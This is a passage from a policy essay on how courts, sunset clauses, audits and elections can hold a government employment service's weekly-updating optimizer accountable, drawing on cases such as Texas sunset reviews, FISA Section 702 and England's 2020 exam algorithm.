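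Kroll and colleagues add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The service could keep its rule secret and still prove that the committed rule, applied to the woman's committed data, produced her result. In Houston, such a proof could have shown teachers, without exposing the code, that SAS had followed its own method. These proofs take a lot of computation, so they are more practical for a simple scoring model than for a very large one.

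When decisions depend partly on chance, officials could keep drawing random numbers until they got the result they wanted. Kroll and colleagues propose that the agency commit to its random number in advance and combine it with one it cannot control, such as a number from a public draw.

A commitment does not preserve the file, so if the service loses version 60, the published string is useless. A proof also cannot show that the woman's data were wrong or that the rule was unlawful. Australia's government, for example, could have proved that it had correctly divided everyone's income by 26 without showing whether the rule was lawful.

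Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that agencies should keep records of four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating the results. They propose this because English judges reviewing a public decision examine such things as whether officials had the legal power to make it and considered the relevant factors, and judges can answer only some of these questions from a model's calculations.

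In the warehouse worker's case, the commissioning records would show who chose life satisfaction as the objective and whether they considered older workers. The model-building records would show which earlier clients' answers version 60 had learned from and whether it passed its tests. The decision records would show what the caseworker saw and whether she could have overruled the software, and the investigation records would show whether anyone had already noticed a problem. A weekly optimizer repeats the model-building stage 52 times a year, so staff would have to automate much of the record-keeping. The judge would then need someone to pick out the few relevant entries, as readers of public change logs do.

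### The EU's record-keeping rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and the organizations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other laws set a different rule. An employment service that kept only the minimum could delete the warehouse worker's logs a year before her hearing.

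The Act is also vague about what must be recorded. For some biometric systems it lists specific items, including the input data that led to a match. For systems that decide on public benefits, it requires only a record of events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring performance, so it does not clearly require a record of which version handled each case. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years, including a description of important changes, but that description does not give a court a working copy of the old version.

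The European Commission's proposed delay also covers these duties, so for systems used in public benefits they would start by 2 December 2027 at the latest. The 2024 Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. National legislatures could act before then by requiring agencies to keep every version and decision record until the time for appeals has passed.

### Reviewing the updating procedure

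Rulings on version 60 will nearly always come too late to affect how version 60 treats people. A court could instead examine the procedure that produces every version. It could ask whether the law allows the service to change its rules this way, whether each update has to pass a suitable test, whether staff run the tests, and whether anyone checks what happens to disabled or older clients. The procedure might last for years, so the case would be much less likely to become moot, and a ruling would bind future versions. The Idaho court was reviewing a procedure as well as a formula when it ordered regular testing.

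In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), the US Supreme Court refused to review the government's whole programme for reconsidering the protection of public lands, because a challenger must identify a particular agency action. A challenge to the way the service updates its software could meet the same objection. A pre-authorized change plan would help if the service issued it as a regulation, because claimants could then challenge a specific document and the service would have to follow it.

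Judges also have less expertise than the people who run the software, and may approve any procedure that looks careful on paper. In *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms* (2021), Noah Bunnell argues that courts too often let suppliers protect their code as a trade secret, and proposes independent state or city commissions to regulate the algorithms that public bodies use. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly called for an AI law and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, because it found that gaps between regulators would leave some people harmed by AI without redress. A regulator could inspect the updating procedure every year without waiting for somebody to sue, and a court could use its findings as evidence.

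The warehouse worker also needs a quick appeal, because reviewing the procedure would not get her a course, and a good procedure can still produce a bad decision. If a tribunal heard her case within four weeks, the software would have been updated only four times since the decision. The caseworker would probably remember her, and there might still be a place on a course starting the next month.

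## Whether sunset clauses and reauthorization produce real review

A court can examine the employment service's updating procedure only if somebody sues, whereas a sunset clause takes effect without a lawsuit. It ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature votes to reauthorize it. Supporters expect the deadline to make legislators consider whether the policy should continue, but legislatures often renew without considering this, or keep funding programmes whose authorization has expired. Expiry has led to real review mainly where somebody had already given legislators good evidence.

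### Jefferson, Lowi and Colorado

Jefferson, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment will be dead in a little under 19 years, and concluded that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". He did not think the power to repeal laws was an adequate substitute for expiration, because no government is designed well enough for the majority to always get its way.

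James Madison was sceptical in his reply, which the University of Chicago Press reprints. He pointed out that property rights depend on laws, so people would fight over those rights whenever the laws were about to expire. But in the first Congress he successfully proposed an expiry date for a law on import duties, as Gersen (2007) recounts in *Temporary Legislation*.

The political scientist Theodore Lowi revived the idea of sunset clauses in *The End of Liberalism* (1969). He thought Congress gave agencies vague powers that organized interests then captured, so he proposed that every law creating an agency expire after five to ten years. Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, and 35 more states followed within about five years. By 1990, roughly a third of the 36 had repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took so much time and money.

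Modern defenders of sunset clauses base their case more on uncertainty than on the rights of generations. Gersen argues that legislators know least about a new risk when they first respond to it, so a temporary law lets them decide again with better information. A temporary law also strengthens the legislature against the executive, because officials who want to keep a power must ask for it again. Sofia Ranchordás makes a similar case for laws on new technologies in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), and wants legislatures to evaluate a law before it expires. These arguments apply well to a policy optimizer, because nobody can predict what it will be doing in four years.

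### Who has to find a majority

An expiry date moves the burden of winning a majority from people who want to end a power to people who want to keep it. Elbridge Gerry made this point in the first Congress, saying that the president or a single house could block the repeal of a law that had no expiry date. If a law has an expiry date, either house can end it by doing nothing.

Suppose 45 of parliament's 100 members want to keep the employment service's optimizer as it is, 30 would keep it only if it gave more weight to the long-term unemployed, and 25 want to scrap it. If the law is permanent, the optimizer will probably continue unchanged, because the 30 cannot amend the law alone and the 25 have little interest in improving a system they want to abolish. If the law is about to expire, the 45 need at least six more votes to renew it, and the obvious way to win them is to give the long-term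 unemployed more weight. Parliament has lost the power to block individual updates, but an expiry date lets it block the whole programme by not renewing the law.

Alexander Hamilton expected a similar benefit from the constitutional rule that Congress may fund the army for no more than two years at a time. He wrote in *Federalist 26* that Congress would have to debate the army regularly, and that the opposition would warn the public if the majority went too far. Gersen finds this plausible but unproven. Temporary laws may pass more easily, and legislators may examine them less carefully at renewal.

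In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) tested whether expiry dates make laws more popular. They asked 1,639 American adults about proposed laws on drug overdoses or the health of people with public insurance. Some laws were permanent, some had a fixed expiry date, and some would expire depending on the results of an evaluation. Expiry dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to back conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to back liberal ones. If legislators react similarly, some governments could use an expiry date to win over doubters without intending a serious review.

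### Texas

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes how Texas has reviewed its agencies under a sunset law since 1977. An agency ends on a date set by statute unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for another 12 years. Before that date, the agency evaluates itself, and the commission's staff investigate and publish their own report. The commission's ten legislators and two public members then hold a hearing and vote on what to recommend.

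In 603 reviews, Texas has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7% of reviews) and merged or transferred another 54 (9%), according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. The legislature has enacted 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001, so legislators do act on the reviews.

It is harder to tell how much sunset reviews improve government. The commission estimates that its 2025 proposals will save $135 million over five years, but it expects $147 million from a single change to prison rehabilitation, so the other proposals have a combined net cost of about $12 million. Stronger evidence comes from the Texas State Auditor's Office, which checked 37 management changes that nine public bodies said they had completed after sunset reviews and found that 33 were fully complete. Those bodies did change how they worked, but the audit did not establish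 whether the public was better off.

The threat of abolition may matter less than regular inspection by trained staff. Nine of the 12 bodies under review in 2024–25 could not be abolished, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Compliance Report* (2025). A policy can also survive the abolition of the agency that runs it. The Sunset commission found that the Texas Lottery Commission had been passive in critical parts of its work. The legislature passed neither of the bills that would have continued the agency, which ended on 1 September 2025. But it moved the lottery to another department, with its own expiry date in 2029.

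Texas law now also requires the state's Sunset Advisory Commission to assess each agency's use of AI. In 2027, the legislature will consider the Texas Workforce Commission, which runs the state's employment services, 12 years after its last review. Software that updated a policy every week would produce 624 versions in that time.

### Programmes that outlive their authorizations

The US Congress continues to fund many activities after their authorizations expire. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 authorizations of spending that had expired before the 2026 budget year began. Congress still provided $494 billion in 2026 for activities covered by 512 of them. Both chambers have rules that can block such spending but have often waived them.

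The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2023* counted 1,108 expired authorizations, 31% more than three years earlier. The money involved hardly changed, falling from $510 billion to $494 billion.

These dates are weaker than a true sunset clause. Legislators use an authorization to tell Congress's spending committees how much money they had in mind for a programme, while a separate law usually creates the programme and stays in force. The spending committees also look at many of these programmes every year. The count therefore proves that Congress missed its chance to reconsider them thoroughly, but not that nobody examined them. It also matters for the design of sunset clauses, because legislators readily ignore a deadline when the programme will continue anyway.

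### Section 702

Missing a deadline had more serious consequences under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. This law let US intelligence agencies make phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collected messages between those targets and Americans, which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) could search without a warrant. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date, and renewed it with a new expiry date in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

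Congress did review the power in 2024. A proposal to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House in a 212–212 tie. The renewal wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law, and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, counts more than 50 reforms in it. But according to Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme who testified to Congress, the same law greatly widened the range of companies the government could compel to help.

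The effect of the reforms is uncertain. The FBI's searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). But after the FBI tightened its own procedures, searches had already fallen to about 57,000 in 2023, before the renewal. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the FBI to make those changes, but that is hard to prove. Goitein adds that the FBI has failed to record some of its searches, so the true number may be higher.

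As the next deadline of 20 April 2026 approached, the House rejected a five-year renewal, and Congress then extended the law by ten days (Nextgov, *Senate passes 10-day FISA extension after House revolt sinks long-term deal*, 2026). On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with heavier penalties for abuse (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The Senate rejected that bill, which also contained a permanent ban on central bank digital currencies (Fox News, *Congress extends controversial spy law for 45 days*). The next day Congress extended the law again, to 12 June.

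As part of the deal for the second extension, two senators asked the government to publish a secret court order on the programme within 15 days. The government had still not published it on 22 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). By then the law had lapsed. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) explained that Democrats had turned against renewal after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. The deadline forced a long debate about surveillance, but the dispute over Pulte's appointment strongly influenced the outcome.

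The surveillance continued after the lapse. A court had reportedly approved another year of it in March 2026, and the law lets existing orders run until they expire, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, they would generally need a court order for each target. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to restore Section 702 through its annual defence bill. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that some senior Democrats want to renew it before the newly elected Congress takes office, so departing members could decide the question.

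### When expiry changed the policy

An expiry date changed American gun law with very little review. In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic assault weapons for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to another bill, but then rejected that bill. The House never voted on a renewal, and the ban ended in September. If the ban had been permanent, its opponents would have had to get a repeal through a Senate in which 52 members had just voted to keep it. A study for the Justice Department had predicted that renewing the ban would have small effects at best, but the House never held a debate in which members could have considered that finding.

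In 2015, an expiry date and an independent review together led Congress to change a surveillance programme. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a temporary provision, the government had been collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The provision had also been due to expire in 2011, but Congress renewed it when many members did not know about the collection. The House intelligence committee had not passed on a briefing document that described it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the programme, and an independent oversight board then examined it. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Section 215 expired on 1 June 2015. The next day Congress, whose members now knew about the programme, restored the provision in a law that ended the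 bulk collection.

### Objections and replies

Critics say that renewal becomes routine. Kysar (2011) argues that expiry dates tend not to give legislators the better information or greater flexibility that their defenders promise. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 supports this view. Every six months, members of Parliament had to decide whether to continue its temporary powers. In September 2020 they debated for 90 minutes and voted 330 to 24 to keep them, but they could not keep some powers and drop others. Defenders reply that a legislature can pay for better preparation, as Texas does, and vote on each power separately.

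Expiry also gives bargaining power to anyone who can block a renewal. In 2017 the lieutenant governor of Texas, Dan Patrick, held up a bill to continue the state medical board and four other agencies. He wanted to force a special session on other subjects, including which public toilets transgender people could use. He got the session, but the legislature did not pass a toilet law. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants to end the automatic abolition of agencies. It complains that interest groups use sunset bills to enlarge government because the legislature has to pass them. Limiting renewal bills to one subject would help. Reducing the harm a lapse does would also help, because people who block a renewal could then demand less. But a harmless lapse also gives legislators less reason to conduct a review, as the federal spending authorizations illustrate.

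Madison's worry about uncertainty applies to colleges that hire teachers and employers that rely on wage subsidies. A legislature can reduce that uncertainty by protecting existing commitments. Texas, for example, lets an abolished agency keep its full powers for up to a year while it concludes its business. Ranchordás argues that temporary laws need not undermine legal certainty, and an expiry date known years ahead is easier to plan around than a sudden repeal.

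The most practical objection is that renewals take up legislative time. The Congressional Budget Office found another 308 authorizations due to expire during 2026, or about six a week. Texas copes partly because it reviews only about 22 agencies every two years and employs permanent staff for the work. A government with 100 optimizers, each with a four-year limit, would need 25 renewals a year. It could combine the minor programmes and give them longer terms, and hold full hearings only for programmes that can take away benefits or impose penalties.

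### France's expiry date for crowd-monitoring software

France's 2023 law for the Paris Olympics set an expiry date of 31 March 2025 for a test of AI crowd-monitoring software and required an evaluation. The evaluation committee found that the software worked fairly well for some purposes, such as spotting people in prohibited areas, but poorly for others, such as finding abandoned luggage.

Parliament had this evidence and still voted to extend the test until 2027. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it had too little to do with the transport bill that contained it. The government then sought another extension through a bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics. An evaluation took place before the deadline, as defenders of sunset clauses recommend, but a rule against unrelated amendments did more to interrupt the test than the committee's findings did.

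### What should expire in the employment service

The employment service and people's right to its help should stay in permanent law, so that unemployed people keep that help if a reauthorization vote fails. Parliament could attach the expiry date to the authority to use an optimizer, to the optimizer's objective, or to the range of changes it may make.

If only the authority expires, parliament votes yes or no on renewal and may say yes to avoid disruption. If only the objective expires, members have to vote on the weights, which is the decision they are best placed to make, but they may never ask whether the optimizer has too much freedom. If only the permitted range expires, the optimizer could keep refitting its model toward an outdated goal. It would therefore make sense for all three to expire together every four years, with a separate vote on each. Parliament could set the first permitted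 range to expire after two years, since it knows least at the start about how the optimizer will use it.

Parliament also has to decide in advance which system the service will use if the authorization lapses, because that affects how hard each side will work to renew it.

| What runs after a lapse | Who benefits if parliament does nothing | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The latest version, with no further updates | People who like the optimizer's recent choices | Policy drift becomes permanent without a vote |
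| The version parliament last approved | People who preferred the old policy | It may not suit current conditions or run on current data |
| A simple rule in the law, applied by caseworkers | Opponents of the optimizer, though clients still get help | Decisions may be worse, and staff may be out of practice |
| Nothing | Opponents of the whole service | Clients lose their help |

The simple rule is the best choice. The law could give each kind of help a fixed share of the budget and let caseworkers choose among them, while people already on a course or subsidy keep their terms. If this left new clients 0.1 points less satisfied on average, a six-month lapse affecting 130,000 people would lower total satisfaction by 13,000 points. That would give parliament a reason to act, but would not be enough to let a small group demand almost anything for its votes. Staff could rehearse by using the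 simple rule in one of the 20 regions for four weeks a year, and the service could compare results for the roughly 1,000 clients involved with those elsewhere.

The renewal of Section 215 in 2011 suggests that the evidence matters as much as the deadline. Before parliament votes, an independent auditor should report how much the policy has changed since the last approval, who has gained and lost, and how clients fared compared with those assigned at random. The report should also estimate what results other weights would have produced and list every court ruling against the service. The minister should have to answer each finding before the vote, because reviewers of PATTERN, the US prison risk tool, have reported the same unresolved racial differences year after year.

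This evidence will always be somewhat old. Suppose the authority expires in week 208, the auditor has to publish six months earlier, in week 182, and the report takes 13 weeks to write. The data would end in week 169. Because the service asks about satisfaction six months after people register, the report could cover satisfaction only for those who registered by week 143, or 715,000 of the 1,040,000 clients. It could show who was working two years after registering for only about 325,000. The service would also apply 26 more updates between the report and the deadline. The law should therefore ban large changes in those months, so that parliament votes on roughly the policy that the auditor examined.

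The sunset date should fall about a year after a general election, which would give new members time to read the report and keep the decision away from members who are about to leave. Parliament will sometimes need a short extension, but the optimizer should stop applying updates during it. Otherwise a government could keep its software running indefinitely through repeated extensions.

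## What voters can judge when policy has changed many times since the last election

A sunset date a year after a general election lets newly elected members decide what the employment service's optimizer should aim for. But hardly any of the voters who choose those members could describe even one of the 208 versions the service used during the previous term. Whether an election can still control the policy depends partly on what people use their votes for.

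### Choosing a programme and judging results

In *Elections and Representation*, Manin, Przeworski and Stokes (1999) distinguish two purposes elections can serve. In the mandate view, parties propose policies, voters choose among them, and the winner carries out its proposals. In the accountability view, voters judge what the government has achieved, and the government tries to do well because it expects to be judged.

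When software can change a policy's rules, an election gives the government a weaker mandate because parties can promise less about those rules. A party could once promise coaching to everyone whose risk of long-term unemployment exceeded 55%, but if software can move that threshold, the party cannot say what it will be in a year. It can still promise an objective, a budget or a guarantee, such as a meeting every two weeks for anyone out of work for more than a year. Voters can easily check a guarantee, but few could say who would gain if a party gave the long-term unemployed a weight of 1.3 instead of 1.2 in the software's objective. An independent office could simulate the effects of each party's weights before the election, much as the Netherlands' official forecasting bureau has published the estimated effects of parties' economic programmes since 1986.

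Manin and colleagues point out that no democracy legally obliges politicians to follow their platforms, and that courts in several countries have rejected citizens' lawsuits over broken promises. No platform can cover every circumstance, so voters have good reason to leave governments some freedom. But a government that breaks a promise normally has to explain itself. When an optimizer updates the policy, a minister could avoid explaining the change by truthfully saying that the promised objective was still the same, even though the share of clients on training courses had fallen from 30% to 24%.

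Voters seem able to hold a government accountable even when policy has changed many times, because they can judge results without knowing the rules. But they need to know how difficult conditions were. Manin and colleagues illustrate this with a government that chooses between two policies, "security" and "efficiency". It gets a private benefit from choosing the wrong one, and values re-election at 2.

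| Conditions | Policy | Government's reward, before re-election | Voters' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Security | Just over 1 | 5 |
| Good | Efficiency | 3 | 3 |
| Bad | Security | 3 | 1 |
| Bad | Efficiency | Just over 1 | 3 |

If voters can see the conditions, they can demand 5 in good times and 3 in bad. A government that meets the demand gets slightly more than 3 in total, which is better than taking 3 and losing office. If voters can't see the conditions, no single standard works in both good and bad times. If they demand 5 and times are bad, the government can't meet that demand, so it takes its 3 and leaves them with 1. If they demand 3 and times are good, it can give them 3 instead of 5 and still win reelection.

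Voters who read that the service's clients have an average satisfaction of 6.3 face the same difficulty, since they don't know what a good service would have achieved in that labour market. An optimizer could help, because under the change plan described earlier the service assigns 250 clients a week at random, and those clients face the same economy as everyone else. Over a year, if everyone replied, the service could compare 13,000 of them with 247,000 others and detect a difference of about 0.035 points in average satisfaction. Voters could learn from this comparison whether the software chose better than chance, but not whether the service had enough money or the right objective.

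### Well-being and the vote

Governments have some electoral reason to care about life satisfaction. In *Happiness and Voting*, Ward (2020) found that national well-being explained more of the variation in European governing parties' vote than economic indicators did. An earlier version, *Is Happiness a Predictor of Election Results?* (Ward 2015), covered 153 elections in 15 countries between 1973 and 2012 and used 134 of them in its main models. Ward matched each election with the last Eurobarometer survey before it, taken about four months earlier on average. These surveys ask roughly 1,000 people in each country how satisfied they are with their lives.

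*Happiness and Voting Behavior* (Ward, 2019) found that life satisfaction explained about 9% of the variation in the governing parties' vote within countries, and economic growth about 6.5%. When the model included both, along with other economic indicators, a rise of one standard deviation in life satisfaction was associated with a gain of about six percentage points in the governing parties' vote share, compared with three for growth. Most of the variation remained unexplained. People also tend to be happier when their own party is in power, which could produce part of the relationship.

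In *Happy Voters*, Liberini, Redoano and Proto (2014) followed the same people in Britain over time. According to Ward's summary, people who became satisfied with their lives were 1.9 percentage points more likely to support the governing party, or 1.6 points after the researchers took their finances into account. People who were widowed became less happy and less likely to support the government. Governments rarely cause these deaths, so this is good evidence that happiness affects votes, but it also suggests that voters don't carefully separate what a government caused from what it didn't.

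The relationship is less consistent in the United States. Chan, Solomon and Cheung (2022) announced their analysis in advance and used surveys of 3.2 million Americans. A one-point fall in a county's life satisfaction on the 0–10 scale predicted a gain for the party out of power of about half a percentage point in presidential elections and 0.84 points in Senate elections. In House districts, the relationship was reversed.

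Even if all these effects are causal, they would put little direct pressure on the employment service. Suppose it raised the satisfaction of all 1,040,000 people it assigned during a term by half a point, in a country with 40 million voters. The national average would rise by only 0.013 points. The British estimate implies that satisfying 100,000 dissatisfied clients would gain the government about 1,900 supporters. Most voters would know the service only through news reports and published scores.

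People whom the service fails may also be less likely to vote. In a survey of about 1,300 Americans that Ward cites, the most satisfied respondents were 6.7 percentage points more likely to vote than the least satisfied, after the researchers adjusted for education, age and other differences. An optimizer that raised the average by neglecting the most discouraged clients would lose the government few votes.

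### The last year of a term

American presidents' chances of re-election depend heavily on the economy in the election year. Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, found that voters do not intend to give that year so much weight. According to Lenz's summary, people said they weighed all four years of a term roughly equally, with slightly more weight on recent years. But when the researchers showed people graphs of the economy under an unnamed president, they judged the whole term largely by how the economy was doing at the end.

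After more than two dozen studies, Healy and Lenz concluded that people want to judge total economic growth over a term but substitute recent figures, which are easier to find. When the researchers gave participants the total, they stopped giving extra weight to the final year.

Other researchers disagree about how short-sighted voters are. LSE's *When evaluating a president's economic performance voters look across their entire record* argues that voters consider much more than a president's final year. Using data from 595 elections in 70 countries, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2024) found that governments benefited from growth in the election year and in their best year, and that the best year mattered more. Voters probably remember earlier years, but not all of them equally well.

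Suppose a policy changes every week, and its clients' average satisfaction was 6.45 in the previous term and then 6.4, 6.3, 6.2 and 6.5 in the four years of this one. A minister could advertise the rise of 0.3 points in the last year, although the average for this term, 6.35, was lower than in the previous term.

### Sharks, football and recessions

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels were much more pessimistic about voters. They estimated that shark attacks that killed four people off New Jersey in the summer of 1916 reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote in the beach counties by about three percentage points. If voters blame a president for shark attacks, they might also blame a good employment service for a recession.

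In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Fowler and Hall (2016) examined all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States from 1872 to 2012. On average, the president's party lost half a percentage point in a county where an attack occurred, an effect not statistically distinguishable from zero. When they applied the original study's method to coastal states in elections without shark attacks, 32% of nearly 600 tests showed an effect at least as large as the original one. Achen and Bartels (2018) replied that part of this reanalysis depended on an error about how New Jersey towns voted in 1916, and that correcting it restored the local effect. They may be right about those towns, but one summer in New Jersey is weak evidence about voters in general.

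A similar dispute concerns a 2010 finding that American incumbents gain votes when the local college football team wins shortly before an election. Graham, Huber and colleagues (2023), working with two of the three original researchers, re-examined it in *Irrelevant Events and Voting Behavior*, along with studies of tornadoes, droughts and floods. They reported that each study held up in some respects and failed in others. Fowler and Montagnes, in *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, looked only at the newly added football data and found that most estimates were in the opposite direction to the original finding. Graham and colleagues accepted in a reply, *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?*, that the evidence was weaker than it had first seemed, but said their critics overstated the case. Müller and Kneafsey (2021), in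 *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, matched sports results with Irish general elections from 1922 to 2020 and local elections from 1942, and found no such effect.

The football finding now looks doubtful, and so does the claim that voters react to almost anything. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018) argue in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that reacting to a real disaster can be sensible. A flood can show voters whether the government had maintained the defences, even though no minister caused it. A recession would similarly show whether anyone had prepared the employment service for one. Voters could reasonably punish a minister who let the optimizer go on sending people to courses for jobs that no longer existed.

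### Who gets the blame

Voters can punish or reward a government only if they know what it is responsible for. Powell and Whitten (1993), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, examined 102 elections in 19 industrialized democracies and found that the economy's effect on the vote depended on how clearly the government was responsible for policy. Parties in a coalition can shift blame to one another more easily than a single party with a majority can shift it to anyone else.

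Politicians can also blame software. In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, and England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers proposed. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had instructed the regulator to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years. The algorithm lowered almost 40% of the proposed grades, and after protests the government abandoned the results within days. Prime Minister Boris Johnson then told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The head of the regulator resigned and the education department's top civil servant lost his job, but Williamson stayed for another year.

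The algorithm had largely produced what the minister asked for. Ministers could make the same excuse with an optimizer, blaming the software or its supplier when satisfaction fell but praising their "intelligent employment service" when it rose.

It is less clear that voters would believe them. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports survey experiments in which American judges received advice from an algorithm or another source. Following the algorithm did not generally protect a judge from blame. But respondents knew who had made the decision, which they often would not know about an employment service.

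### Timing gains for an election

If voters give the final months extra weight, a government has reason to make those months look good. In William Nordhaus's model in *The Political Business Cycle* (1975), voters' memories fade, and inflation takes time to respond to lower unemployment. A government can therefore stimulate the economy before an election so that unemployment is lower on polling day and inflation rises afterwards. Richard Nixon, for example, pressed the chairman of the Federal Reserve for expansionary policy before the 1972 election.

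Of the nine countries Nordhaus studied, the cycle was clear in Germany, New Zealand and the United States, but implausible in Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain. *Political Budget Cycles in New versus Established Democracies* (Adi Brender and Allan Drazen, 2005) found that governments ran larger deficits in election years mainly in new democracies, where voters and journalists had less experience of this tactic.

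An optimizer could make it easier to shift benefits to the year before an election, and harder for voters to notice. Suppose a training course lowers a person's satisfaction by 0.2 points in the first year and raises it by 0.3 in each of the next two, while a cash bonus raises it by 0.2 in the first year and has no effect after that. The course is worth twice as much in total. If the service gives 50,000 people the bonus instead of the course in the year before an election, their total satisfaction will be 20,000 points higher that year and 30,000 points lower over the following two years than if they had taken the course.

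The minister would not have to order this. If the service surveyed clients after two weeks instead of six months, the optimizer would arrive at the bonus on its own. An objective with a fixed deadline, such as the average score in the last quarter of a parliament, could have the same effect even if nobody considered the election when writing it.

### Making the minister answer for the results

The simplest response to blame-shifting is to name a minister who must answer for the optimizer, sign every change to its objective and defend the results. Parliamentary systems already have a convention that ministers answer for their departments, but a law making one minister responsible for an optimizer's objective and results remains a proposal. In January 2021 the whole Dutch government resigned after the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly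 with the help of a self-learning risk model. Two months later, the prime minister's party won the election and gained a seat. The pandemic dominated that campaign, and each voter had only one vote to judge everything the government had done. A named minister would make responsibility clearer, but voters might still care more about other issues.

Independent publication has a longer record. Britain's national statistics office publishes figures on dates it announces in advance, and in 2017 it stopped showing them to ministers early. Giving voters totals for a whole term worked in Healy and Lenz's experiments, but the researchers showed people the figures directly, and voters might never see them during a real campaign. For the employment service, the statistics office could publish one page two months before each election. It would show average satisfaction over the term and over the previous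 one, the comparison with randomly assigned clients, and the total change in policy since parliament last approved it. Nobody has tested such a report for a policy that an optimizer updates.

Governments have also restricted official action before elections. British civil servants generally avoid starting major new initiatives during a campaign, and American states must finish any systematic removal of ineligible voters from the rolls at least 90 days before a federal election. A ban on changing an optimizer's objective before an election would extend this idea, but it is only a proposal. For the employment service, 90 days would be far too short. The service surveys clients six months after they register, so the answers it collects in the final year of a term come from people who registered between weeks 130 and 182. To protect that year's scores, the ban would have to start in week 130,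 a year and a half before the election.

The optimizer could still respond to a recession during the ban, since only its objective would be fixed. But if parliament discovered in week 140 that the objective was harming disabled clients, waiting until after the election would be hard to defend. The law could allow an exception if most opposition members agreed. The ban's dates are also harder to set where the prime minister can call an early election. There, the law could instead require the statistics office to keep publishing results under the old objective for two years after any change, so that a minister could not hide them by switching to a more flattering measure.
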